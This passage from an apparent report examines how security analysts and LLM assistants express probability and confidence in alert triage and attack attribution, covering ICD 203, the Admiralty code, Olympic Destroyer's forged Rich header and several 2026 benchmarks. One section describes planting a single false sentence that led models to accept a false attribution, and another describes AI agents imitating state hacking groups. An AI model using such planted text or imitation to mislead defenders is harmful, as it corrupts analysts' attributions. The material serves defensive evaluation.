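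0.5 × (0.05 × 50) + 0.5 × (0.05 × 20) = 1.75 reviews

Recovering the logs is worthwhile if the work and delay are less of a burden than the 8.25 reviews it saves. The first server has no logs to recover. A note that gave only "50%" would not show this difference.

A near-certain verdict can also rest on poor evidence, as with the assistant that answers "benign, 99.9%" to every alert. The assistant should report low analytic confidence alongside that number, so that the SOC knows it is based on the share of benign alerts in the queue and not on evidence about the particular alert.

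The STIX confidence field can hold either a likelihood or a level of analytic confidence, but not both, and its conversion tables mix the two. The value 15 means "Low" on one scale and "Very Unlikely" on another. If a sender enters 15 because logs were missing, the recipient may think the sender considers an attack very unlikely. Similarly, 0 means "None" on the first scale and "Impossible" on a third. The field also takes only whole numbers, so a 0.4% probability must be entered as 0 or 1. STIX lets senders define extra fields, so a SOC can send the exact probability and the analytic confidence separately.

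### Rating the sources

The Admiralty code, which began in British naval intelligence, is a system for rating individual pieces of evidence. In NATO's version, raters grade the source with a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) and the information with a number from 1 (completely credible) to 5 (improbable). They use F or 6 when they cannot judge. A probably true report from a usually reliable source is B2. Raters should assign the letter and the number independently, so that a reliable source does not make a doubtful report look more credible.

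The code's separate ratings for source and information suit a common triage problem. Suppose the assistant messages an employee to ask whether a strange login was hers, and the reply says it was. The answer is plausible, so the information might rate a 2, but an attacker who controls her account may have written it, so the source might rate an F. Reaching her by phone at a number on file would justify a better source rating.

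The separate "cannot judge" rating is also useful because it distinguishes missing evidence from balanced evidence. OASIS preserves this distinction by leaving the confidence field empty for a 6 and converting a 3 ("possibly true") to 50. However, its table converts only the number, not the letter, so the employee's reply would get a fairly high score of 70.

### How readers interpret the words

Official definitions help only if readers know and use them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested four ICD 203 terms on 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each person read eight sentences from American intelligence reports, including a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. They then gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the writers had in mind.

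One group saw only the words. The second could click a link to the table of official ranges, the third could hover over a term to see its range, and the fourth saw the range in brackets after the term.

| Format | Overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

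Overlap is the part that two ranges share, divided by the whole span they cover. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the overlap is 10 percentage points out of 19, or 53%.

The link and the hover text had little effect, partly because fewer than half of the people who had them used them. This is a good reason for an assistant's interface to print the number in the verdict itself. The brackets worked much better, but readers in that group could copy the printed range. It is more surprising that 18% of their best estimates still fell outside it. Participants did not have to act on their estimates, so the experiment measures understanding and not the quality of decisions.

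An earlier experiment by Budescu and colleagues, summarised by Wintle and colleagues, used sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Readers' best estimates fell inside the panel's official range 21% of the time when the sentences used words alone, and 30% when they also gave the range in brackets. The panel's overlapping categories may have contributed to the poor agreement. For example, "likely" means anything above 66%, which includes everything that counts as "very likely".

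Wintle and colleagues also found that participants' interpretations varied more for negative terms. Their best estimates had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This suggests writing "very likely benign" instead of "very unlikely to be malicious", though the experiment did not use security alerts. When participants saw the terms on their own, they gave "almost no chance" a higher probability than the official range and "almost certainly" a lower one. Readers who did the same would interpret an assistant's strongest benign verdicts as weaker than intended.

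Individuals can differ this widely even when averages are stable. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a synthesis by Mosteller and Youtz of 20 studies covering 52 expressions, which found broad agreement between populations on most of them. A notable exception was "possible", a word that anyone could easily use when writing about a suspicious login.

### Recommendations hidden in words

Probability words also imply advice. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. Wintle and colleagues describe a medical example in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of being effective as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a control group had assigned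 the two phrases the same probability. Similarly, an analyst may investigate an alert described as "some possibility of an attack" but close it if the description is "quite uncertain that this is an attack".

*Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* reports experiments in which both intelligence analysts and non-experts calculated more accurately with single figures than with words. Ranges such as "0.70 to 0.80" had no advantage over words. So a SOC that wants to multiply a probability by the cost of a miss needs a single figure, even though a range in brackets helps readers understand a term.

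### How language models read the words

Language models interpret probability words as well as write them, for example when an assistant summarises an analyst's notes or one model judges another's investigation. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites earlier work in which models translated such words into numbers much as people do, except that the models' own beliefs about a statement distorted the translation. If this also happens in triage, a model that already rates an attack as likely could interpret a colleague's "unlikely" as a higher probability than the colleague meant, and the colleague's opinion would do less to correct the model if it was wrong.

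*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tests the words alone, without a speaker or a statement. This shows how a model interprets a word by default, but even if the model closely agrees with people on such a test, the rest of an alert could still distort its interpretation. A SOC could check for this by placing the same sentence from an analyst in a plainly benign case and a plainly malicious one, then asking the model what probability the analyst meant. Passing numbers instead of words between models would avoid most of the problem.

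*Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, a study of senior decision-makers, recommends that PHIA develop guidance on communicating uncertainty when AI has contributed to an assessment. The decision-makers were more willing to trust such an assessment when non-AI sources they could interpret supported it. This supports naming the logs behind a triage verdict so that the analyst can open them.

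### A vague note rewritten

Here is an invented triage note of an unhelpful kind:

> Unusual sign-in for a finance user. Possibly malicious but probably just travel. Medium confidence. Recommend monitoring.

"Possibly" and "probably" leave the probability of an attack anywhere below 50%. "Medium confidence" could describe the verdict or the evidence, and "monitoring" leaves unclear whether to close the alert. The rewritten version follows the standards above. It includes a row for assumptions because PHIA also asks analysts to distinguish judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions.

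| Field | Rewritten note |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Needs review |
| Probability of attack | 12% ("very unlikely" in ICD 203) |
| Analytic confidence | Low. The log most likely to settle the question has not arrived. |
| Evidence examined | Sign-in at 03:12 from a Lisbon address and a laptop that are both new for this user. The password was correct and someone approved the prompt on her phone. Her calendar shows a trip to Lisbon this week. |
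| Evidence missing | Mailbox log for the hour after the sign-in. The export is running two hours late. |
| Assumption | The trip went ahead as the calendar shows. |
| What would change the verdict | If the log shows a new rule forwarding her mail outside the company, the probability rises to about 80% and the verdict becomes malicious. If it does not, the probability falls to about 1% and the verdict becomes benign. |
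| Next step | Check the log at 06:00. If it is still missing, phone the user on the number on file. |

The probabilities in such a note have to fit together. The current 12% must be an average of the 80% and the 1%, weighted by how likely each result is. If q is the chance that the log shows a forwarding rule, then

0.80q + 0.01(1 − q) = 0.12

which makes q about 14%. A note that gave 12% now, 80% after a bad log and 15% after a clean one would be incoherent, because the probability would rise whatever the log showed. Software can check for this before an analyst reads the note.

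The official term, "very unlikely", is the weakest part of the rewritten note because it sounds like advice to close the alert, even though 12% is six times a 2% closing threshold. A SOC that does not have to follow ICD 203 could leave the term out.

### The objection of false precision

The usual argument against numbers is that they look more exact than the evidence allows. PHIA gives this as its reason for using words, since most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data. Wintle and colleagues recount that staff in a Canadian intelligence unit at first resisted when their colleague Barnes promoted numbers beside the words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". They objected especially to percentages, because readers might think that someone had calculated them scientifically. The staff grew used to the numbers over the eight-year trial, from 2004 to 2011. Barnes reported that the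 practice drew more attention to the judgements themselves, but this is one manager's account of one unit, without a comparison group.

Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, argue that words prevent fine distinctions and remain imprecise even when numeric ranges are attached to them. A word's vagueness is also a poor guide to how uncertain the analyst is. When readers' estimates of "unlikely" vary by 21 points, the variation comes from the readers and would be just as wide if the analyst had excellent evidence. An analyst can show doubt explicitly by giving a number with a separate statement of analytic confidence.

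Some evidence also suggests that people can distinguish more levels of probability than the official scales offer. Wintle and colleagues cite studies in which forecasters of intelligence-like events could distinguish nine to twelve levels. This supports writing "10%" or "30%", but gives little support for a figure as precise as "97.3%".

Using numbers may make a forecaster seem less credible. Collins and Mandel tested an earlier finding that forecasters who used numbers seemed more credible. They confirmed the advantage for low-probability forecasts that proved wrong, but it reversed for low-probability forecasts that proved right and disappeared for high-probability ones. A benign verdict is in effect a low-probability forecast of an attack, and most benign verdicts are right, so a SOC has no reason from these results to expect that numbers will make its assistant more persuasive.

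PHIA's concern that numbers imply false precision is a strong reason to avoid them when an agency judges a single event, such as who was behind a particular intrusion. It is a weaker reason in triage, where a SOC may have thousands of similar past alerts and can test whether the precision is false. The SOC can round the assistant's probabilities to coarser steps on past alerts with checked outcomes, then compare the log loss before and after. If rounding does not worsen the log loss, the extra digits carry no useful information and the assistant should stop printing them.

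## Attributing intrusions: past cases and tests of language models

Once a SOC knows that an alert is a real attack, somebody will ask for an attribution, which is a judgement about which group or state carried it out. The answer can change the response because gangs seeking a ransom and intelligence services seeking documents tend to target different machines.

### Clusters, groups and states

Analysts attribute intrusions at three levels. The lowest is a cluster, a set of intrusions that seem to be the work of the same people because they share something, such as a server or an unusual piece of malware. The next is a named group that researchers have followed for some time, such as Lazarus. The highest is the state behind the group, which for Lazarus is North Korea.

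An attribution can identify the right state but the wrong group. In January 2022, an operation called WhisperGate hit Ukrainian government bodies. In *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, Adamov and Carlsson (2025) trace how the attributions by Microsoft, ESET and CrowdStrike changed over time. They accept that the culprit was Ember Bear, which belongs to Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. However, the technical clues overlap with those of Sandworm, which is GRU Unit 74455, so an analyst could have blamed Sandworm and still correctly attributed the operation to Russia.

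An assistant should therefore give a probability for each level of attribution. Suppose it puts Ember Bear at 55%, Sandworm at 35% and everyone else at 10%. It cannot name the group with much confidence, but it can report a probability of at least 90% that the GRU was responsible, because both groups belong to the GRU.

### What each kind of evidence is worth

| Evidence | Innocent reasons for a match | How an attacker could fake it |
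|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure (servers, domains, addresses) | Many customers rent from the same hosting companies | Rent where another group rents, or take over one of its servers |
| Code | Groups use the same free tools and buy the same malware | Copy from published samples |
| Working methods | Most groups rely on the same common techniques | Follow another group's public profile |
| Targets | Several states want the same secrets | Attack extra victims that suit another state, which takes effort |
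| Secret intelligence (intercepted messages, informants) | Few | Difficult without knowing what the agency can see |

Secret intelligence is the hardest evidence to fake, but also the hardest for anyone else to check. Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, points out that the organisations holding it may be the least willing to share it, because sharing could expose their sources.

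Security companies have hoped to identify attackers largely by their working methods, which are harder to change than servers. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) used ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques and the groups that use them, to test how distinctive these methods are. Only 34% of the 152 groups in the catalogue had a technique that no other listed group used.

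Software distinguished more of the groups in the first catalogue, where 73% had a program that no other group used. In Malpedia, a catalogue of 800 groups, only 24% did. Saha and colleagues pooled both catalogues and added details from more reports, but still found nothing unique to 64% of the groups. Even behaviours that appear unique to one group may just not have been reported in others yet.

Imitating a known group has also become easy. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the public profiles of five state-backed groups and had them attack practice networks. In the ten intrusions that succeeded, 55–80% of the techniques the agents used were on the assigned group's list. Some of that overlap would occur without imitation, because the lists include techniques that dozens of groups share.

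### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018 a cyberattack disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The official website went down, spectators could not print their tickets, and reporters at the opening ceremony lost wireless access. Talos judged with moderate confidence that the attackers had used malware later known as Olympic Destroyer.

Within days, researchers had found features in it that earlier reports linked to China, Russia and North Korea, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Talos went through the clues:

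- North Korea: the malware looked for a file called `evtchk.txt`, a name much like those in malware that Bluenoroff, an offshoot of Lazarus, had used against a bank in Bangladesh. Its routine for wiping large files also overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes, as Bluenoroff's did.
- China: the security company Intezer found that it shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by the group APT3. It also had a function for generating encryption keys that Intezer had seen only in malware from another group, APT10.
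- Russia: it stole passwords and spread through networks much as NotPetya had done in June 2017.

Silicon UK's *Olympic Destroyer Malware Used False Flags* also mentions a suspected motive, that Russia was retaliating for the ban on its athletes over state-sponsored doping.

Most of the technical clues were weak. The APT3 tool and NotPetya's password theft both derived from Mimikatz, a free program that anyone can download. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (14 February 2018) declined to name a culprit. It suggested that the odd mixture of overlaps might be a false flag, meaning evidence planted to blame someone else.

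The Rich header looked like a much stronger clue. Programs built with Microsoft's tools usually contain this small hidden block, which lists the tools and how many components each one produced. The header in Olympic Destroyer's wiper was identical to one in a Bluenoroff sample. SecurityWeek reported that it appeared in no other file in the database of the Russian security company Kaspersky.

Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the rest of the program, as they describe on Securelist, the company's research site. The header listed the components of a small program built with Visual Studio 6, a version from the 1990s. But the wiper contained start-up code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces, and it referred to a Windows library that did not exist when version 6 came out. The header matched the Bluenoroff sample perfectly but not the wiper, so somebody must have copied it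 across. The researchers also found another version of the wiper, apparently compiled less than two hours after the attack, whose header looked genuine. They think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

This showed that the header was forged, but not who forged it. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of GRU Unit 74455 over Olympic Destroyer, NotPetya and other attacks. No court has tried them. If the charges are right, the similarities to NotPetya were good evidence of who was responsible, though in 2018 they looked no more reliable than the other similarities. Talos even suspected that the attackers had planted some unused code, from an exploit NotPetya had relied on, to mislead analysts.

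It is also unclear how confident Kaspersky was at the time. In its announcement, Kaspersky said its researchers had reached a preliminary conclusion that this was a Lazarus operation, then revisited it after finding inconsistencies at the affected site. On Securelist, however, they wrote that the match had felt like a false flag from the beginning. Only a probability recorded that February would show which account is more accurate, and nobody seems to have published one.

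### Counting one copied tool twice

The file name and the wiping routine look like two clues pointing to Lazarus. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% probability that Lazarus was responsible, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that each clue would appear in 80% of Lazarus attacks of this kind and in 10% of attacks by others. (All of these numbers are invented.) Each clue then multiplies the odds by 8. If the analyst treats them as independent, the result is

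1/4 × 8 × 8 = 16, or a 94% probability

But both features were already public, because the defence company BAE Systems had described them in its reports on Bluenoroff's malware. An impostor who copied one would probably have copied the other. The correct calculation asks how much the second clue, B, adds once the first, A, is known:

odds after both = odds before × P(A | Lazarus)/P(A | other) × P(B | A, Lazarus)/P(B | A, other)

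If anyone who has the first feature also has the second, whether by reusing the old code or by copying it, the last fraction is 1. The odds are then 1/4 × 8 = 2, or a 67% probability. An assistant that reads ten articles repeating the same two similarities could make this mistake with each article, so it should trace each clue to its origin before counting it.

An analyst could make a different mistake with the Rich header by ignoring forgery. Suppose the chance that an unrelated program has the same header by coincidence is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the odds by 100,000 would give a probability of 99.996%. But if 2% of other attackers would forge this header, the match can multiply the odds by at most 50, and the probability is at most 93%.

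Once the header is known to be forged, it counts as evidence against Lazarus, which had little reason to forge its own header. If Lazarus would do so in 0.1% of its attacks, and others would forge it in 2% of theirs, the odds that Lazarus was responsible fall from 1/4 to 1/80, a probability of about 1%.

### How firms and governments state their confidence

Threat-intelligence firms mostly use labels to express confidence in an attribution. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* defines "Confirmed" as full confidence that activity belongs to a group, "Suspected" as high or moderate confidence, and "Possible Association" as low confidence. These labels are hard to score because a reader cannot tell how often a "Suspected" link should be right.

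Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives each piece of evidence default ratings from the Admiralty code. But if two highly rated clues come from the same copied tool, they should still count as only one piece of evidence.

Firms also use temporary labels to avoid naming a culprit too early. Mandiant, which Google owns, keeps "uncategorized" clusters of activity under labels such as UNC1878 until it has enough evidence to merge them with a known group. Mandiant warns against rash attributions, but also argues that requiring too much evidence before merging clusters delays action against important threats. Packetlabs describes similar labels at Recorded Future and, formerly, at Microsoft.

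An assistant could copy this practice by reporting, for example, "Same operators as UNC1878, 85%; sponsor unknown." This answer is useful because a SOC can block a cluster's servers without knowing which country the operators work for.

Governments tend to switch between reporting likelihood and reporting analytic confidence. In January 2021 American agencies described the attackers behind the compromise of the software company SolarWinds as "likely Russian in origin". That April the White House named Russia's foreign intelligence service and said the intelligence community had high confidence in the attribution. The April statement was more specific but gave no likelihood, so readers could not tell how much the probability had risen.

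### Can language models name the attacker?

In *CTIBench*, Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024) replaced the names of attackers and their campaigns in 50 public threat reports with placeholders, then asked five models who was responsible. GPT-4 named the right group in 52% of cases. Another 34% of its answers were "plausible", as when it attributed MuddyWater's work to APT35, another Iranian group.

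The test measured only accuracy, and the models could have seen some of the original reports in training. GPT-4 was right on 18 of the 31 reports from before its knowledge cutoff (58%) and 8 of the 19 later ones (42%). It may have done better on the earlier reports because it had seen them in training, but the gap could easily be chance, and Gemini 1.5 named more groups correctly on the later reports.

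*AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) includes a successor to that test, which rewrites each of 100 reports as a list of facts about what "they" did. GPT-5 got 39% right, and 63% when it could search the web. This test didn't measure confidence either. The source reports are public, and the published example still includes the attackers' domain names, so a search could find the report that names the attackers. A SOC with a new intrusion has no such report to find. GPT-5 is also well behind the models of late 2026, so 39% is a poor guide to what current assistants can do.

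Specialised training seems to improve attribution. *CyLens* (2025) reports accuracies of 80% and 84% for two models built for threat intelligence, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. Accuracy alone does not show whether such models learned to attribute attacks or memorised the answers.

Adamov and Carlsson also tested ChatGPT on WhisperGate. Its answers pointed most clearly to Ember Bear after fine-tuning or when they supplied further intelligence. They conclude that a properly tuned model can solve the attribution problem, but one case whose answer was already public is weak evidence for that.

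### Tests that measured confidence

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, measured calibration, but not on attribution from evidence. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 to extract details, including the group's name, from 350 real reports averaging about 3,000 words. This is a reading task, because the report usually names the group. In a second task, which tests memory, the models received a group's name and description and had to supply facts such as its country.

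Without examples in the prompt, the models extracted the right group 87–89% of the time and gave the right country 70–78% of the time. For GPT-4o, the only model whose token probabilities were available, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16 for the group and 0.19 for the country. Fine-tuning worsened these to 0.25 and 0.35. The ECE figures are based on the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, not on confidence it stated. The attacks date from 2020 or earlier, and Mezzi and colleagues assume that the models' training data already covered the groups.

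In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) tested newer models on the same collection and asked them to state their confidence from 0 to 100. On the larger part of the collection, the ECE for group names was 0.53 with GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.65 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The more expensive GPT-6.1-Sol was also badly overconfident across the three kinds of item tested, which included vulnerabilities and attack techniques.

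These errors are so large partly because the answer key lists only the main group, vulnerability and techniques for each attack, while the models listed everything the report mentioned. Qian estimates that 66% of the apparent errors were background mentions, 20% were relevant items missing from the key, and only about 1% had no support in the text. The stated confidence was still far too high when Qian scored it against re-examined labels.

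In the test with the more worrying result for attribution, Qian added one sentence to the report in each of 45 cases, falsely blaming an unrelated organisation for the attack. DeepSeek's model accepted the false attribution in 73% of cases and GLM in 96%, both with high confidence. Planting such a sentence takes far less work than forging a Rich header. Qian did not run this test on GPT-6.1-Sol.

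A model can also give no attribution when the evidence is too weak. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026) describes a malware classifier, not a language model, that works this way. In its hardest test, 87% of the samples came from groups absent from its training data. The classifier named no group for 94% of those samples, and its reported precision on the samples it did classify was 92%.

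Those figures are inconsistent if precision covers every sample that received a name. Out of 1,000 samples, 870 would come from unknown groups, and the classifier would wrongly name about 52 of them. Even if it correctly named the other 130, only 71% of its attributions would be right. The 92% must come from a different calculation, perhaps one that leaves out the unknown groups, so a SOC should not read it as the chance that a named attribution is correct.

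### Why calibration is harder to check than for alerts

A security operations center may close thousands of alerts a month, but a set of 100 attributions counts as a large test. In small tests, a perfectly calibrated assistant can look overconfident by chance. If it assigns 90% confidence to each of 20 attributions, it has a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right.

The right answer is also often disputed. Firms draw the boundaries between groups differently, and Google says that one firm's groups can rarely be matched exactly to another's. In one of Qian's comparisons, counting groups' alternative names as correct raised the measured precision of DeepSeek's model from 0.39 to 0.57. Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) analysed 13,308 public reports in *The CTI Echo Chamber* and complained of inconsistent reporting standards and a lack of structured data.

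The firms whose attributions serve as the test answers also write much of what the models learn from. Suppose 10% of their published attributions are wrong and an assistant has learned all of them. It would repeat the mistakes and score 100% against the test answers. If it also reported 100% confidence, it would appear perfectly calibrated, although only 90% of its attributions would be correct. An assistant that caught every mistake and reported the same confidence would score 90% and look overconfident.

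Published cases are probably also easier to attribute than average, because firms keep the doubtful ones in unnamed clusters. The attribution tasks in CTIBench and AthenaBench always have a named group as the answer, so an assistant never gets credit for saying that the attacker isn't a known group.

Exercises avoid the dispute over labels because the organisers know who attacked. In the experiments by Balassone and colleagues, the same AI model ran every intrusion, whichever group it was imitating, so an assistant that answered "APT28, 90%" would be wrong. Such tests could measure how easily an imitation misleads an assistant, but not how often real attackers imitate each other. Without that figure, nobody can say whether the 2% in the Rich header calculation should be 0.2% or 20%.

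## Tests of AI assistants on labelled alerts

Triage is easier to test than attribution, because researchers can stage an attack on a network and then work out which alerts it set off. Several groups published such tests in 2026. Assistants missed half of the attacks in some and almost none in others. Much of the difference seems to come from how much of the investigation the assistant had to do itself.

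### Five approaches on ALERT-BENCH

Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH in October 2026. They replayed four days of recorded activity on a company network, including an attack, through the open-source SIEM Wazuh. The assistant receives one alert, runs its own searches of the SIEM for more evidence, and then escalates or dismisses the alert. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from the attack.

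They compared five ways of organising the work, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
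| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 (70.2%) |

Direct-Prompt was the cheapest, missed the fewest attacks and raised only one false alarm. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text and missed the most attacks. GPT-4.1 is an older model, so these miss rates matter less than the investigation records, which show how the assistants went wrong.

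The approaches often missed different attacks. At least one approach caught 199 of the 225 attacks, and all five missed the other 26. Disagreement between them is a useful sign that a verdict is uncertain. Of the 905 alerts that all five dismissed, 2.9% were attacks, compared with 8.2% of the alerts that Direct-Prompt dismissed. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the five did so would catch 88% of the attacks, but it would also have to review 143 benign alerts and pay for five investigations of every alert.

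### How the investigations failed

Many missed attacks followed searches that found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. Direct-Prompt dismissed 80.0% and 27.6%, respectively. On benign alerts, finding records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

More searching did not solve the problem, because it also produced more empty results. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty searches. Once it had evidence, ReAct judged it about as well as Direct-Prompt did. On the 120 attack alerts where both found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct 79. The link between empty searches and fewer escalations is a correlation, and some attacks may both leave few traces and look harmless. But none of the five approaches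 checked whether the assistant had searched enough before it dismissed an alert.

Self-review made the verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but reversed 79 correct ones, mostly by escalating benign alerts. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and reversed 132 correct ones, and its review reduced the number of attacks it caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the assistant had found no new records and had only reinterpreted the ones it had. A SOC that asks an assistant "are you sure?" may therefore get a different verdict that is no more accurate.

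The assistants also investigated too little before dismissing alerts, although dismissal is riskier than escalation. All five approaches ran roughly as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and four of them had found less evidence when they dismissed. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

### What an empty search is worth

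Suppose an assistant puts the probability of an attack at 20% and searches a log for further signs. An attack would leave a record there 60% of the time, and benign activity never would. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

P(attack | nothing found) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.08 / 0.88 = 9%

The empty search roughly halves the probability to 9%, which is still far above a 2% threshold for closing the alert. It would take three independent empty searches of this quality to get below that threshold. Searching the same log again with slightly different words adds little if the attacker deleted the record.

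An empty result is weaker evidence against an attack if benign activity often leaves a record too. If it does so half the time, finding nothing lowers the probability of an attack only from 20% to about 17%. If the sensor was offline, the search would find nothing whether or not there was an attack, so the probability stays at 20%. A triage note should therefore record whether the search found nothing or failed, and how likely an attack was to show up in the log.

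In ALERT-BENCH, empty searches were almost useless as evidence that an alert was harmless. Across the five approaches, 1,148 investigations ended in a dismissal after no search had returned a record, and 211 of those alerts were attacks. That is 18.4%, about the same as if the assistants had dismissed alerts at random, since attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample.

### How AIDA reduced the misses

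Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the investigation into four roles. The Strategist chooses the searches and commits to a verdict. The Executor, which is ordinary software without a language model, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The Judge decides or asks for another round of searches. The Judge can dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of a benign explanation or the investigation is sufficiently complete.

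In one case, a user's account had logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist called this an attack with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that every login had succeeded and come from the same internal address, as happens when a mail program reconnects. The Judge closed the alert with 90% confidence, and it was benign.

On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed seven (3.1%) of the attack alerts. It escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), only 12 of which were benign. Attacks are unusually common in this sample, so even a perfect assistant would have escalated 18.0% of the alerts. With the same error rates in a queue where one alert in a thousand is an attack, about 8% of AIDA's escalations would be attacks.

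The debate between the roles did not reduce the number of missed attacks. Every case ended after one round, and the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time to close a benign alert that the Strategist would have escalated. The Strategist had therefore already identified all 218 attack alerts that AIDA escalated.

The Strategist's instructions may explain much of the improvement. They state that dismissing an alert is the higher-stakes decision, that an empty search is not evidence that an alert is benign, and that in reconnaissance, where attackers probe a system for weaknesses, the alert itself may contain the only sign of an attack. Giving Direct-Prompt the same instructions would show how much the division into roles contributes. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.917, against 0.952 for all the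 roles together, a difference that could be due to chance.

The advice about reconnaissance also fits this benchmark very well. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two rules about faulty web requests, which fired when the attacker guessed directory names or scanned WordPress for weaknesses. Neither rule fired on anything benign, so a filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. Nobody could have known to use that filter in advance, but its success shows how narrow the test is. Only five attack alerts involved anything other than web reconnaissance, and AIDA missed four of them.

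AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second scenario with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft, and raised two false alarms among 317 benign alerts. It missed one attack because the Strategist's search was too narrow. The Strategist looked for a web address that the attacker had requested only once during a long scan, so it found only the original alert, and the Adversary and the Judge accepted that evidence. Both scenarios come from the same family of recordings, so a test on another organisation's logs would be more informative.

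AIDA's roles report their confidence at each step, but Tsegai and colleagues scored only the verdicts, so their results don't show how often a dismissal with 90% confidence is right.

### A model at the end of a detection pipeline

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) scored the confidence that a language model stated in its verdicts. The study simulates a company of 200 people whose systems resemble published descriptions of Google's. Conventional software combines weak signals about a person, device or service into an alert with a risk score. A language model then reads the alert and up to 25 of the events behind it, and gives a verdict with a confidence level. If the verdict is benign with at least 70% confidence, the alert is closed.

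Canale counts attacks as well as alerts, and calls an attack "erased" if the model closes every alert that would have led an analyst to it. Before the model reviewed any alerts, the software had detected 39 attacks and was raising 32.7 false alarms a day.

| Model and closing rule | False alarms per day | Attacks erased |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, 70% confidence | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
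| Gemini 4, 70% confidence | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, 90% confidence and risk score below 0.9 | 7.3 | 11 of 39 (28%) |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms. The stricter rule kept six of the attacks that flash-lite had removed, but it both required higher confidence and limited risk, so the table does not show which change helped.

The models' stated confidence was not very informative. The two Gemini models had Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18, and an assistant that answered "50%" every time would score 0.25. A Brier score alone does not distinguish poor calibration from poor discrimination. The models were more reliable when citing evidence, and never cited an event that was missing from the material they had received.

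Canale's recommended pipeline limits which alerts the model may close. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 go straight to analysts. The model judges the rest and can close an alert only if it is at least 90% confident. In three simulated worlds, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and the other 25 depended on it. With Gemini 4 as the model, all 25 reached analysts, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

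Canale concludes that the policy, rather than the model's stated confidence, kept attacks from being closed. Two findings support this: 102 of the attacks were outside the model's control, and a small model that Canale fine-tuned stated 90% confidence in every answer, so it passed any confidence requirement up to that level. The evidence is less clear for Gemini 4. In a replay of its answers, the closing rule as a whole kept four attacks from being closed, and confidence was part of that rule.

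Gemini 4's perfect record on the 25 attacks also depended heavily on redundant alerts. It closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that stayed open. A SOC whose attacks typically set off one alert each could not rely on this. The sample is small too. A model that erases 11% of attacks would erase none of 25 about one time in twenty. In three new simulated worlds, Gemini 4 erased four attacks.

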